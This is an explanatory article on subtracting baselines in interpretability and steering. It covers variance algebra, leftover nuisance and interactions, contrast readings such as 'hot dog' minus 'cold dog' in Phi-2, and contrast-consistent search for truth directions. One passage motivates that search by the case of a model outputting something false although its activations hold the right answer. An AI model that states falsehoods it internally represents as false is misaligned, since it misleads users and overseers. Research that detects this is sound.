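# Subtracting a baseline in interpretability and steering: what it removes, what it deletes and what it adds

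## What a subtraction cancels and what it leaves

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute between input and output, and many of its methods work by subtraction. A researcher records a language model's internal state on one input, records a second state as a baseline, and subtracts the baseline from the first. The baseline may come from another prompt, an average over many prompts, a different layer or another version of the model. Whatever the two states share should cancel, leaving what the researcher wanted to see. Researchers often use the same difference for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state while it runs.

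A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer in turn computes an output from the stream and adds it back in. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by its output matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

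The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a vector from a middle layer, or to a difference of vectors, and gives a ranked list of tokens that a person can read. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, ideally one per concept. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one input, copies in an activation from a run on another input, and measures how much the output changes.

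Patching involves subtractions of its own. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, studied how two vision-language models read values off bar charts. They made pairs of charts that differ in one respect, such as the height of a bar, and copied activations from the original run into the altered one. For each run they computed a margin M, the log-probability of the original chart's answer minus that of the altered chart's answer, and reported

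R = (M_patched − M_altered) / (M_original − M_altered).

R is 0 if the patch leaves the preference unchanged and 1 if it fully restores the preference. The altered run is the baseline in both the numerator and the denominator, so the scale of R depends on the choice of alteration.

### The additive picture

The usual justification for subtracting is a model in which an activation is a sum. For inputs A and B, write

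h_A = c + s_A + n_A + e_A
h_B = c + s_B + n_B + e_B

Here c is the part the two share and s is the signal, the part the researcher wants to isolate. The nuisance n is any other systematic property of the input that someone could mistake for the signal, and e is noise. (The same prompt normally gives the same activation, so "noise" here means the haphazard variation from one prompt to the next.) Subtracting gives

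h_A − h_B = (s_A − s_B) + (n_A − n_B) + (e_A − e_B).

Subtraction removes the part the two sides share. The signal and the nuisance each remain only to the extent that the two sides differ in them. The noise terms do not cancel unless they happen to be alike.

The shared part is worth removing because it is large. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ojorgensen (2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, over short ChatGPT-written fantasy stories, and did the same for science fiction and for sports. When projected through the output matrix at layer 29 of 48, all three averages had the same top seven tokens, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive", which are unrelated to the topics. After ojorgensen subtracted the centre, meaning the average activation over general text, the fantasy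 vector gave "Elven", "warrior" and "enchantment", and the science fiction vector gave "interstellar" and "asteroids". The post admits that this evidence is anecdotal, but the difference between the lists before and after subtraction is clear.

A careful researcher goes further and builds a matched pair, two inputs that differ only in one intended respect. But activations can differ even where the inputs match. In the bar-chart study, the lower part of a bar looks identical in both charts of a pair, yet patching the image tokens there restored about a third of the margin in one model (0.33) and half in the other (0.49). Patching the region around the changed top restored 0.78 and 0.94. Either the image encoder had already spread information about the height down the bar, or some of the patched tokens covered parts of both regions.

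### Averaging over many pairs

One pair is rarely enough, so most methods average. With N inputs in each class, the difference-in-means is

d = (1/N) Σ h_A,i − (1/N) Σ h_B,i

which for paired inputs is the same vector as the average of the N pairwise differences. If the noise in a single pairwise difference has standard deviation σ, and the pairs are independent, the noise in d has standard deviation σ/√N. A hundred pairs cut it tenfold, and ten thousand pairs cut it a hundredfold.

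Averaging over more pairs makes a vector more precise, but it doesn't reduce the bias from an unwanted difference that points the same way in every pair. Suppose every loving sentence in a data set ends in an exclamation mark and every hateful one in a full stop. Each pair then contributes the same punctuation difference, so the average contains it at full size. If that difference has size 0.5 and the noise per pair has standard deviation 1.4, the punctuation is hard to detect in a single pair. With ten thousand pairs, the noise in the average falls to 0.014, and the punctuation difference looks as well established as the signal.

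### When subtracting adds noise

A baseline carries noise of its own, and subtracting it can leave the result noisier than before. For any two quantities a and b,

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b).

Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, use this rule for clinical trials, where a is a patient's score after treatment and b the score before. They point out that the change score, a − b, has more variance than the final score when a and b are only weakly correlated. If a and b have equal variance v and correlation r, the variance of the difference is 2v(1 − r), which is below v only when r exceeds 1/2.

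Let a and b be the values of one activation coordinate on two prompts. Suppose each is the sum of a shared component, such as the prompts' common topic, and its own independent noise. If the shared component has variance 9 and each noise term has variance 1, then a has variance 10. Subtracting b from a removes the shared component but leaves the noise from both, so the variance falls to 2. If the shared component instead has variance 0.25, subtraction removes little and still brings in b's noise, so the variance rises from 1.25 to 2.

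The threshold of 1/2 applies to the choice between a − b and a alone. Someone who wants the difference between two classes has to subtract anyway and only chooses whether to pair the inputs. Pairing helps whenever the covariance is positive. In the first example, it reduces the variance of the difference-in-means from 20/N to 2/N. In the second, the reduction is only from 2.5/N to 2/N.

Nothing in the algebra requires taking away exactly one whole baseline. Replace b by k·b, and the variance becomes Var(a) + k²Var(b) − 2k Cov(a, b). Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

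k* = Cov(a, b) / Var(b).

In simulation, this is known as the control-variate result. Botev and Ridder's *Variance Reduction* gives the variance that remains at this coefficient as (1 − ρ²) times the original, where ρ is the correlation of a and b. Haugh's *Simulation Efficiency and an Introduction to Variance Reduction Methods* (2017) uses the example of estimating a region's average midday temperature from randomly chosen days when its true average rainfall is known. Rain falls mostly in the cold season, so if the sampled days are wetter than average, they probably include too many cold ones, and the temperature estimate should be raised. The size of the correction depends on how temperature varies with rainfall, and nobody would expect it to be one degree per millimetre. A coefficient of one is also a choice when subtracting activations, although it looks natural because both quantities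 are in the same units.

| Common variance | Private noise | Correlation | Variance of a | Variance of a − b | Best k | Variance at best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Plain subtraction is close to the best in the first row and much worse than no subtraction in the second. Medical statisticians reached the same conclusion about trials. *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance* (Senn, König and Posch, 2026) compares the raw outcome, the change score and an analysis that estimates the coefficient from the data. In large samples, the estimated coefficient never gives a higher variance than the other two, whatever the correlation. In small samples, estimating the coefficient loses some precision, so fixing it at zero (the raw outcome) or one (the change score) can give a lower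 variance.

The control-variate method subtracts k times the baseline's deviation from its own average, whereas a researcher working with activations may simply compute a − 0.9b. This leaves a tenth of the constant shared part in place, and in GPT-2 XL that constant part is large enough to outweigh everything else. The constant needs a coefficient of one, even when a smaller coefficient is best for the fluctuations. Another option is to delete a whole direction from the activation instead of subtracting a mean. Even the k that minimises variance can leave a systematic nuisance untouched, so low variance does not guarantee a correct answer.

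### Four ways for a difference to mislead

*Leftover nuisance* is nuisance that differs between the two sides and so survives the subtraction, like the exclamation marks above. In a real example, ojorgensen subtracted the general centre from the average of the sports stories, and the top tokens were words like "swirling" and "clenched", which sound more like melodramatic fiction than sport. The centre came from general text, so subtracting it left in whatever was peculiar to stories. Subtracting the average over stories of all genres instead gave "applause", "cheering", "scoreboard" and "Wembley".

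The opposite loss is *cancelled signal*, which is present on both sides and disappears along with the rest of the shared part. It is harder to notice because the difference vector contains no trace of it. Psychologists who study self-control often subtract a person's performance on easy trials from their performance on trials that require holding back a response. *Task-General Efficiency of Evidence Accumulation as a Computationally Defined Neurocognitive Trait* argues that this discards what matters most, how efficiently a person gathers evidence for a decision on either kind of trial. In one such task, efficiency on the two kinds of trial correlated at 0.73. In a large non-clinical sample, the subtracted scores were negligibly related across tasks and did not predict self-reported self-control, while the unsubtracted efficiency estimates formed a coherent factor that was modestly correlated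 with self-regulation (r = 0.18).

Two factors have an *interaction* when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The additive picture has no term for this. We have strong reason to expect interactions inside a language model, because the meaning of a phrase like "hot dog" is not the sum of the meanings of "hot" and "dog".

Last, a *subtraction artifact* is an apparent finding that comes from the baseline or the subtraction itself and is absent from the model's normal operation. Even if a and b are unrelated, subtraction makes a − b correlate with b. When their variances are equal, the correlation is −0.71, by a formula in Clifton and Clifton's paper. In a blood-pressure trial, this can make an ineffective treatment look most effective for the patients who started with the highest pressure. Subtraction also tends to make a difference vector point away from its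 own baseline, so finding that it does is not a discovery about the model.

A popular early steering vector, the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate", shows how the baseline can add content. In the additive picture ojorgensen describes, the result is (love + centre) − (hate + centre) = love − hate. Unless the model represents love and hate as exact opposites, this vector combines more love with less hate, and the "less hate" part was never in the activation for "Love". That addition may be welcome for steering, but it is likely to mislead anyone who reads the vector as a description of what the model represents on "Love". ojorgensen also steered the small version of GPT-2 with fantasy minus sports, on a prompt about a boy kicking a football. The steered completion took the boy to a lake and a magical creature, while the unsteered one took him to the gym. One completion isn't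 enough to tell whether adding fantasy or removing sport caused the change.

### The crossed design

A single subtraction cannot separate an interaction from the effect of one factor. Four measurements can, if they cover every combination of two factors. Reading a bar chart makes a convenient example because the arithmetic is familiar. Let a bar reach either half or three quarters of the way up, on an axis that ends at either 20 or 40. The values to read off are:

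| | Axis to 20 | Axis to 40 | Effect of the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar at one half | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Bar at three quarters | 15 | 30 | +15 |
| Effect of the height | +5 | +10 | |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the levels of the other factor, which is 7.5 for the height and 12.5 for the axis. The interaction is the difference between the differences, 10 − 5 = 5, and is the same whether calculated along the rows or down the columns. Someone with only the first three charts (10, 15 and 20) would add the two separate effects to 10 and predict 25 for the fourth, but the true value is 30.

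Suppose the four cells have the values c, c + p, c + q and c + p + q + i. Adding the first factor changes the value by p when the second is absent and by p + i when it is present. A researcher who makes only the second comparison will take p + i for the effect of the first factor and can't tell from that comparison that i is included. The size of i also depends on the units. The interaction vanishes when we take logarithms of the chart values, because the underlying rule is multiplication. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether a model shows an interaction just because one measures probabilities and the other log-probabilities.

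Niu and colleagues ran a crossed experiment of this kind inside their two models. They took the activations that carry bar height from one chart and those that carry the axis scale from another, then patched both into a single run. For comparison, they took both sets from one chart that contained both changes. InternVL3.5-8B did about equally well either way. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could also combine activations from separate charts, but with lower restoration, so its activations for height and scale seem to depend somewhat on the chart they came from.

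### How brain imaging met the problem

Neuroscientists dealt with the same issues decades earlier. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders measured how long people took to respond to a light, and how long they took to respond to a light of a particular colour. The difference was about 50 milliseconds, which he took as the time needed to tell colours apart. According to Raichle's *Behind the scenes of functional brain imaging*, subtraction became the working strategy of brain scanning, with images of blood flow in place of reaction times. Petersen and colleagues applied it to words in 1988. *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years of PET* describes how people in the experiment looked at or listened to single nouns, repeated them, or produced a related verb ("eat" for "cake"). From the results and other deductions, the team assigned word forms, semantic associations, articulation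 and other functions to separate brain regions.

The strategy depends on *pure insertion*, the assumption that adding a mental process to a task leaves the other processes unchanged. Donders's critics had doubted this because having to judge the colour might change how people press the key. Raichle replied that scanning settles the matter, because a change in any process would show up in the images. That is a fair point about regions that switch off when the task gets harder, and his own data contained some. But Raichle also warned that images can mislead about decreases. Subtracting a scan at rest from a scan during hand movement shows an increase in the motor cortex. Reversing the order shows an apparent decrease there, even though activity never fell below its resting level. And even a scan of every region can't identify an interaction inside one region, because the extra activity looks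 just like the effect of the added process.

Karl Friston, Cathy Price and colleagues made that objection in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996). They argued that pure insertion does not hold for the brain, and that a crossed design can test this assumption, which a subtraction has to make. Their demonstration concerned the inferotemporal cortex, which responds when people recognise objects. Retrieving a name did not activate the region by itself, but it strongly changed the region's response to objects when people retrieved the names of what they were looking at. Comparing naming objects with merely viewing them would therefore have wrongly suggested that name retrieval activates the region by itself, while a comparison based on retrieval alone would have missed the region's part in naming.

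Two years later Friston, in *Imaging neuroscience*, gave a hypothetical example that resembles how interpretability researchers label directions and neurons. Suppose a visual region responds more to words than to strings of letter-like shapes. It could be a "word-form area", or it could respond to any string of letters, and more strongly when the reader silently retrieves a sound for it. In the second case, the preference for words depends on signals from elsewhere and would disappear without them. Only an experiment that varies letter strings and sound retrieval independently can distinguish these explanations.

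In a later retrospective, *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), Friston and Price called the idea that the extra activation belongs to the added process their "first misconception". By then, their unit had not run an experiment with fewer than two factors for nearly a decade. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer from 2025, still teaches subtraction as a useful starting point. It recommends trying a variety of control conditions and presents interaction designs as one way to go further.

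## Reading "hot dog" minus "cold dog" through the vocabulary

One of the simplest ways to read the difference between a model's activations on two prompts is to project it onto the model's vocabulary. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) does this with "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, continues the first with "too spicy for the child" and the second with "shivering in the snow". Its activations must therefore distinguish the food from the animal somewhere in the model, and Tuomi set out to find where.

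### From two prompts to two lists of words

The procedure has four steps and involves no training:

1. Run both prompts and record the activation at the same token position after every layer.
2. At each layer, subtract the cold-dog activation from the hot-dog activation.
3. Multiply the difference by the output matrix to get one score per vocabulary token.
4. Read the tokens with the highest scores, which belong to "hot dog", and those with the lowest, which belong to "cold dog".

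If u_t is the row of the output matrix for token t, its score is

u_t · (h_hot − h_cold) = u_t · h_hot − u_t · h_cold.

A token that scores highly on both prompts therefore drops out. A token that is unlikely after either prompt can top the list, as long as its two scores differ enough. (This equality holds because Tuomi leaves out the rescaling that the model normally applies before the output matrix. Putting it back preserved the top five tokens.)

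nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens, reported that the middle layers of GPT-2 made sense when read this way. Belrose and colleagues later called the method "often brittle" in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). On the two dog prompts it is close to useless. At the final token, "was", the middle layers give "not", "more" and "so" for both. The difference gives food words from layer 8 onwards, such as "delicious", "flavor" and "tast" (a piece of "tasty" or "tasted"). The other end of the list has "grooming", "Paw" and "Bark".

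Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, had already used the same subtraction for steering, padding the two prompts to equal length. Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, had decoded such differences into words. They gave two reasoning models 200 maths problems and asked for either a "detailed" or a "concise" reasoning process. In the middle layers, the difference gave "detailed" and "extensive" at one end and "concise" and "shorter" at the other. Because "detailed" and "concise" were in the prompts, the reading alone can't show whether the difference reflects an internal setting for how long to reason or a trace of the wording.

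The hot-dog reading is better evidence on this point, because neither prompt contains "delicious". At layer 1 the difference just echoes the input, with "hot" and "fiery", but food words appear at later layers.

### What a mismatched pair lets through

For the reference reading, Tuomi starts both prompts with "My grandmother said that". At layer 20, the difference between the short prompts without it points in nearly the same direction as the reference, with a cosine of 0.85 (1 would mean the same direction). Lowercasing only the first letter of "The cold dog was" cuts the cosine to 0.64. The highest-ranked food token falls from rank 3 to rank 12, counting from zero, and "sold" and "more" rank highest.

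This is leftover nuisance, which Tuomi measured separately by comparing "The hot dog was" with "the hot dog was". At layer 20 that difference has a norm of about 40, against about 68 for the food contrast, and its top tokens are fragments such as "NEY" and "ENE". A nuisance of that size, added at right angles to the signal, would turn the difference vector by about 30 degrees. The food contrast's top tokens are food words again by layer 24.

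Tuomi blames the position of the mismatch. At layer 8 the first token's activation has a norm of 941, compared with about 45 for other tokens, and Tuomi argues that the model amplifies any difference there. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had documented such large activations in many models, including Phi-2. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest coordinate reaches about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These large values barely depend on the text. Setting four of them to zero ruined the model, but setting them to their averages made almost no difference, so they act as a constant that later layers rely on.

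*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first token is special. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same transformation to it in every prompt. This turns its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward layer amplifies enormously, producing a spike. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced a spike when they came first.

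But their results fit poorly with Tuomi's explanation. Each layer rescales the vector before using it, which makes the spiked tokens in Llama 2 7B almost identical whatever the words were. Later layers should therefore get almost the same input from a spiked "The" as from a spiked "the". The capital letter may instead have influenced the other tokens in the earliest layers, before the spike formed. The measurement is still valid, but its cause is uncertain because Tuomi reports no test with the same mismatch further into the sentence.

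Whatever the cause, the remedy is to start both prompts with the same few words, which keeps the contrast away from the first token. TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of experiment, puts a start token before every prompt by default, which has part of the same effect.

A mismatch does more damage at the token where the researcher takes the reading. Tuomi compared "I spent the whole afternoon reading the novel and found it extremely dull" with a version about watching a lecture. When both sentences ended in "dull", the difference at layer 20 gave "literary" and "novels" on one side and "lectures" and "students" on the other. Tuomi then changed the last word of the lecture sentence to "boring". The norm of the difference at layer 1 rose from 3–5 to 30, and word endings such as "ers", "ed" and "ly" obscured the content until the last few layers. "Boring" and "dull" mean nearly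 the same thing, but they are different tokens, and the early layers do a lot of processing on the current token.

Matching also lets a researcher choose what cancels. After "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", Phi-2 predicts the same next token, "is". Subtracting at "Japan" cancels that shared prediction, and the late layers give "capitals" and "city" for the first prompt and "denomination" and "devalue" for the second. At "is", the predictions differ, and the lists become "Tokyo, London, Paris" and "yen, dollar, yuan". The subtraction therefore picks out the relation at "Japan" and the answer at "is", though the prompts differ by the same word at both positions.

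Exact matching is sometimes impossible. Tuomi compared real inventors with fictional ones, such as "Nikola Tesla" with "Ludvig von Vogelkirche", whose names differ in length by seven tokens. The Tesla side gave "alternating" and "electric", while the Vogelkirche side gave only pieces of the name. The pattern held when Tuomi used a fictional name of the right length. The differences were also larger between real and fictional people than between two real people, but Tuomi calls this result only suggestive because the unequal lengths could have contributed.

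### One matched prompt, a hundred sentences or five dogs

Tuomi also used an average as the baseline, subtracting the mean activation over 100 English prose sentences, each as long as the target and read at the same position. This removes what is typical of prose, mainly articles and punctuation, but leaves much else. For "My grandmother said that the hot dog was", the top tokens at layer 20 were still "not", "made" and "always". "Delicious" came first at layer 24, and food words filled the top places only at layer 28. An average over arbitrary web text, including code and lists, gave even noisier results. Similarly, subtracting ojorgensen's general centre left traces of fiction in the sports vector.

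Averaging over several matched prompts lies between these options. Tuomi subtracts "cold dog", "angry dog", "old dog", "pet dog" and "stray dog" from "hot dog" in turn, then averages the five differences. Coldness and anger each enter mainly through one difference, so averaging reduces each to about a fifth of its size in that difference.

Averaging over the five baselines reduces noise less than averaging five independent pairs would, because the same hot-dog activation enters every difference. If each prompt has independent noise of variance 1, a single difference has variance 2, the average of the five has variance 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, and the average of five independent pairs would have variance 0.4. The shared activation also makes the differences more similar to each other. Tuomi cites their pairwise cosines of 0.72 to 0.84 as evidence of a stable food direction, but two differences with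 the same first term have a cosine of about 0.5 even when the three activations are unrelated and equally long. The reported cosines should therefore be compared with 0.5 rather than zero.

The average also keeps anything the five baselines have in common. They are all live dogs, so it should contain "less like a pet" at full strength as well as "more edible". I therefore don't think the method can isolate edibility with these baselines, although Tuomi describes it as a way to do so.

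Averaging did bring out words that a single pair had missed. Tuomi repeated the experiment on Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two smaller models, and took the reading at "dog" instead of "was". The middle columns give the rank of the best food token, counting from zero:

| Model | One pair | Five baselines averaged | Probe's probability of food: hot dog / cold dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
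| Pythia-1.4B | 17 | 3 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 20 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

Pythia's list now included "sandwiches", "eaten" and "lunch". Qwen improved too, but its food words stayed outside the top ten.

The last column comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that Tuomi trained to separate the activations of foods such as "steak" from those of animals such as "poodle". In all three models, the probe classified "dog" as a food in "hot dog" and as an animal in "cold dog". Qwen's activations therefore carried the distinction even though the subtraction produced no food word. The probe is more sensitive than the subtraction, but it needs labelled examples rather than just a second prompt.

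Tuomi also gives a *visibility threshold* for deciding when a token stands out from chance. A vocabulary is so large that some token will line up fairly well with any vector. Let f be the squared cosine between the difference vector and a token's row in the output matrix. For a vector with d coordinates and a vocabulary of V tokens, the threshold is

f* = m / (d + m), where m = 2 ln(2V).

In Phi-2 the threshold is 0.89%. At "was", "delicious" reaches 1.9% by layer 24. At "dog", "fried" ranks first in layer 5 with only 0.6%. The logit lens favours tokens whose rows in the output matrix are long, so a token can rank first without being well aligned. The threshold is a little strict for "fried", because it is set for a chance match with any token, and few of those would be food words. In Pythia, averaging raised the food reading at "dog" to about 1.3 times the threshold, but in Qwen the reading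 stayed below it.

Some of the failures may come from the lens rather than the subtraction. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) points out that the logit lens assumes all layers use the same coordinates. The newer Jacobian lens first maps a vector through the average effect of the later layers. According to *MicroLens* (2026), such refined lenses often make an idea readable several layers earlier. *MicroLens* also shows that models do not use everything a lens can read. In a two-step recall task, the intermediate answer was readable at two tokens, but editing showed that the model used it at only one. Tuomi tested the hot dog example causally with activation patching and found that the food reading depends on "dog" in early layers and on "was" in later ones.

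### Edible and not a pet

The list at one end is about food and the list at the other is about animal care, which suggests that the prompts differ in more than one respect. Tuomi built a separate direction for each candidate difference. Edibility is the average activation for foods (steak, sausage, burger) minus the average for objects (rock, chair, brick). Petness is the average for pets (puppy, kitten, poodle) minus the average for the same objects. Temperature is "hot" minus "cold" across nouns like soup and coffee. At layer 20, the hot-dog difference has a component of +21 along edibility, −20 along petness and +15 along temperature.

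Tuomi then moved the cold-dog activation towards the hot-dog activation along each direction and measured the food fraction, P(food) / (P(food) + P(animal)), for the next token. The fraction was 0.00 before any change and 1.00 after adding the full difference.

| Layer | Edibility alone | Petness alone | Edibility and petness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
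| 20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At layer 20, making "cold dog" either more edible or less of a pet hardly changes the prediction, but doing both changes it almost completely. The interaction is 0.98 − 0.03 − 0.01 + 0.00 = 0.94, nearly the whole effect. Changing the temperature alone does nothing, although its component in the difference is not much smaller than the other two.

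Seeing this requires the crossed design, because a contrast along one axis can't reveal it. Someone who tested only edibility at layer 20 would conclude that it barely matters, and a test of petness alone would suggest the same. Neither steak nor a rock is a pet, so comparing them can't show petness blocking the food reading. The word lists contain both poles, but they come from a linear operation that adds the contributions of the two axes, so they can't show that later layers need both.

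The size of the interaction depends on the scale, as with the bar charts. A fraction can't go below 0 or above 1, so changes near either end are hard to see. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the two separate effects at layer 20 would add up exactly to the joint effect if the starting food fraction were about six in a million. If it were one in a thousand, adding them would predict a food fraction of only 0.24. Tuomi gives the starting value as 0.00, which is compatible with both. Whatever the scale, neither change alone made food the more likely prediction at that layer.

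The edibility and petness axes also overlap, with a cosine of 0.37. Both subtract the same set of objects, which tends to make them more alike. The result comes from one prompt pair in one model. It also relies on intervening along chosen directions, which can make a direction look causal when the model does not normally use it.

### The same contrast in five networks

Tuomi next asked whether the particular words mean anything. Tuomi read four contrasts in each of five versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random starting weights: wonderful against terrible, hot against cold, tomorrow against yesterday, and French against Japanese. The top-ten lists had an average overlap of 0.08 (shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens in the two lists), so two networks typically shared one or two words out of ten. For the positive film review, one network gave "capture" and another gave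 "tail".

The distinction itself was more stable. Tuomi chose anchor words for each concept and its opposite, and the difference vector raised the scores of the concept's words more than those of its opposite in all 20 combinations of network and contrast. Tuomi therefore advises testing for an expected concept with anchor words or an intervention, rather than relying on which tokens come top. This makes the method better at confirming a guess than at making a discovery, since a reader would not infer a good review from the token "tail".

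The 20 out of 20 result is less impressive than it looks, because three of the four contrasts break Tuomi's own rule about the current token. For hot against cold, for example, the reading is at the words "hot" and "cold", so part of the margin may reflect which word the model has just processed. Only the film reviews end in the same token, "I", and their margin was positive in all five networks.

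Tuomi built all the pairs by hand and chose the most illustrative of several hundred readings to publish, without giving a success rate for the rest. Tuomi also judged by eye whether each list of tokens was coherent, which is a lenient test because Tuomi already knew the prompts. A stricter test would have raters match unlabelled lists to prompt pairs.

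## Searching for truth in yes/no contrast pairs

Tuomi knew in advance how the two dog prompts should differ in meaning. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses subtraction for a harder task. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), tries to find which statements a model represents as true, using no examples labelled true or false. Such a method would be most valuable where people can't check the answers, or where a model outputs something false although its activations contain the right answer.

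### Both answers to every question

CCS starts from a list of yes/no questions. For "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", then records the activation at the last token of each. One of the two texts is true, but the method has no information about which. The activations h⁺ and h⁻ also differ because the texts end in different words, and this difference is likely to be much larger. To remove it, Burns and colleagues centre each side on its own mean:

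h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺
h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average over all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ is the average over all the "No" texts. Subtracting μ⁺ from each "Yes" text should remove anything that all the "Yes" texts share, including the "Yes" at the end.

A linear probe then turns each centred activation into a probability that the text is true, P = σ(θ·h̃ + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

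L_consistency = [P⁺ − (1 − P⁻)]²
L_confidence = min(P⁺, P⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always gives 0.5 also has zero consistency loss, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. For a new question, the predicted probability of "yes" is the average of P⁺ and 1 − P⁻.

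The losses don't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set. This uses a little information from the labels and means that no method in their comparison of probes can score below 50%.

Across ten data sets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2%. Asking the models directly, with a threshold that makes half the answers "yes", gave 67.2%. A probe trained on labelled examples reached 83.7%, so CCS recovered only part of what was there to find. (These averages leave out a sixth model, T0, whose training had included nine of the ten data sets.)

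Burns and colleagues also found evidence that the probes were not just picking up quirks of one data set. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other tasks. They also put a series of absurd answers before the questions, which reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from the model imitating falsehoods.

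### The pairs do most of the work

Burns and colleagues' own comparison casts doubt on the idea, suggested by the name of CCS, that the method succeeds because truth is logically consistent. They tried two other methods that don't use the CCS losses. The first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to the centred differences h̃⁺ − h̃⁻. The second searches for a direction along which these differences fall into two clumps.

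| Method | Mean accuracy, five models | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, split evenly | 67.2 | 90.5 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| PCA on the differences | 70.1 | 65.3 |
| Two-clump search on the differences | 70.2 | 79.0 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7 | 90.5 |

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that PCA is 97–98% as effective as CCS. In the table, PCA's accuracy is 98.5% of CCS's for the five models. Comparing gains over chance is fairer, since guessing gives 50%. PCA gains 20.1 points and CCS gains 21.2, so PCA achieves about 95% of CCS's gain. PCA did much worse than CCS on T0, but the two-clump search beat CCS there, so that gap isn't evidence for the consistency loss either.

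PCA on differences does, however, reward something similar to the two losses. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show this with the formula for the variance of a difference. Let a and b be the positions of the two centred activations along some direction. Then

Var(a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab].

The first two terms are large when the positions a and b are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last is large when they have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Emmons's observation therefore shows that the particular losses aren't needed, but opposition between the two answers may still matter, because taking differences already favours it.

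*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested CCS with each loss removed in turn, using Llama 2 7B and five data sets on which CCS works well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, but fell to 60–70% with only the consistency loss. A direction along which the activations hardly vary gives probabilities near 0.5 for every text. The two probabilities in each pair then add up to about 1, which satisfies the consistency loss whatever the direction represents. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with high variance, and in well-made pairs truth is often one of those.

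### How centring can delete the truth

The centring step causes trouble of its own. In the additive picture, and ignoring noise, the difference between the two activations for one question is

h⁺ − h⁻ = u + y·t.

The vector u is the effect of ending in "Yes" instead of "No", and t is the effect of being true instead of false. The number y is +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Let p be the share of questions whose right answer is yes. The average of y is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so centring both sides subtracts u + (2p − 1)t from every difference. This leaves

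- 2(1 − p)·t when the right answer is yes
- −2p·t when the right answer is no.

The wording effect u has gone, as intended. The variance that remains along t, as a multiple of its squared length, is

p·[2(1 − p)]² + (1 − p)·[2p]² = 4p(1 − p).

| Share of "yes" answers | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left along t | 1 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0 |

If every right answer is yes, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false. Every text on a given side then has the same truth value, so the centring removes the truth signal completely.

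Partial imbalance also puts the dividing line in the wrong place. At p = 0.9, the questions answered "yes" lie only 0.2t from zero, and the rest lie 1.8t away on the other side. If noise along t has a standard deviation of 0.5t, a probe pointing exactly along t would be right 98% of the time with balanced answers but only 69% of the time at p = 0.9, where answering "yes" to everything would be right 90% of the time.

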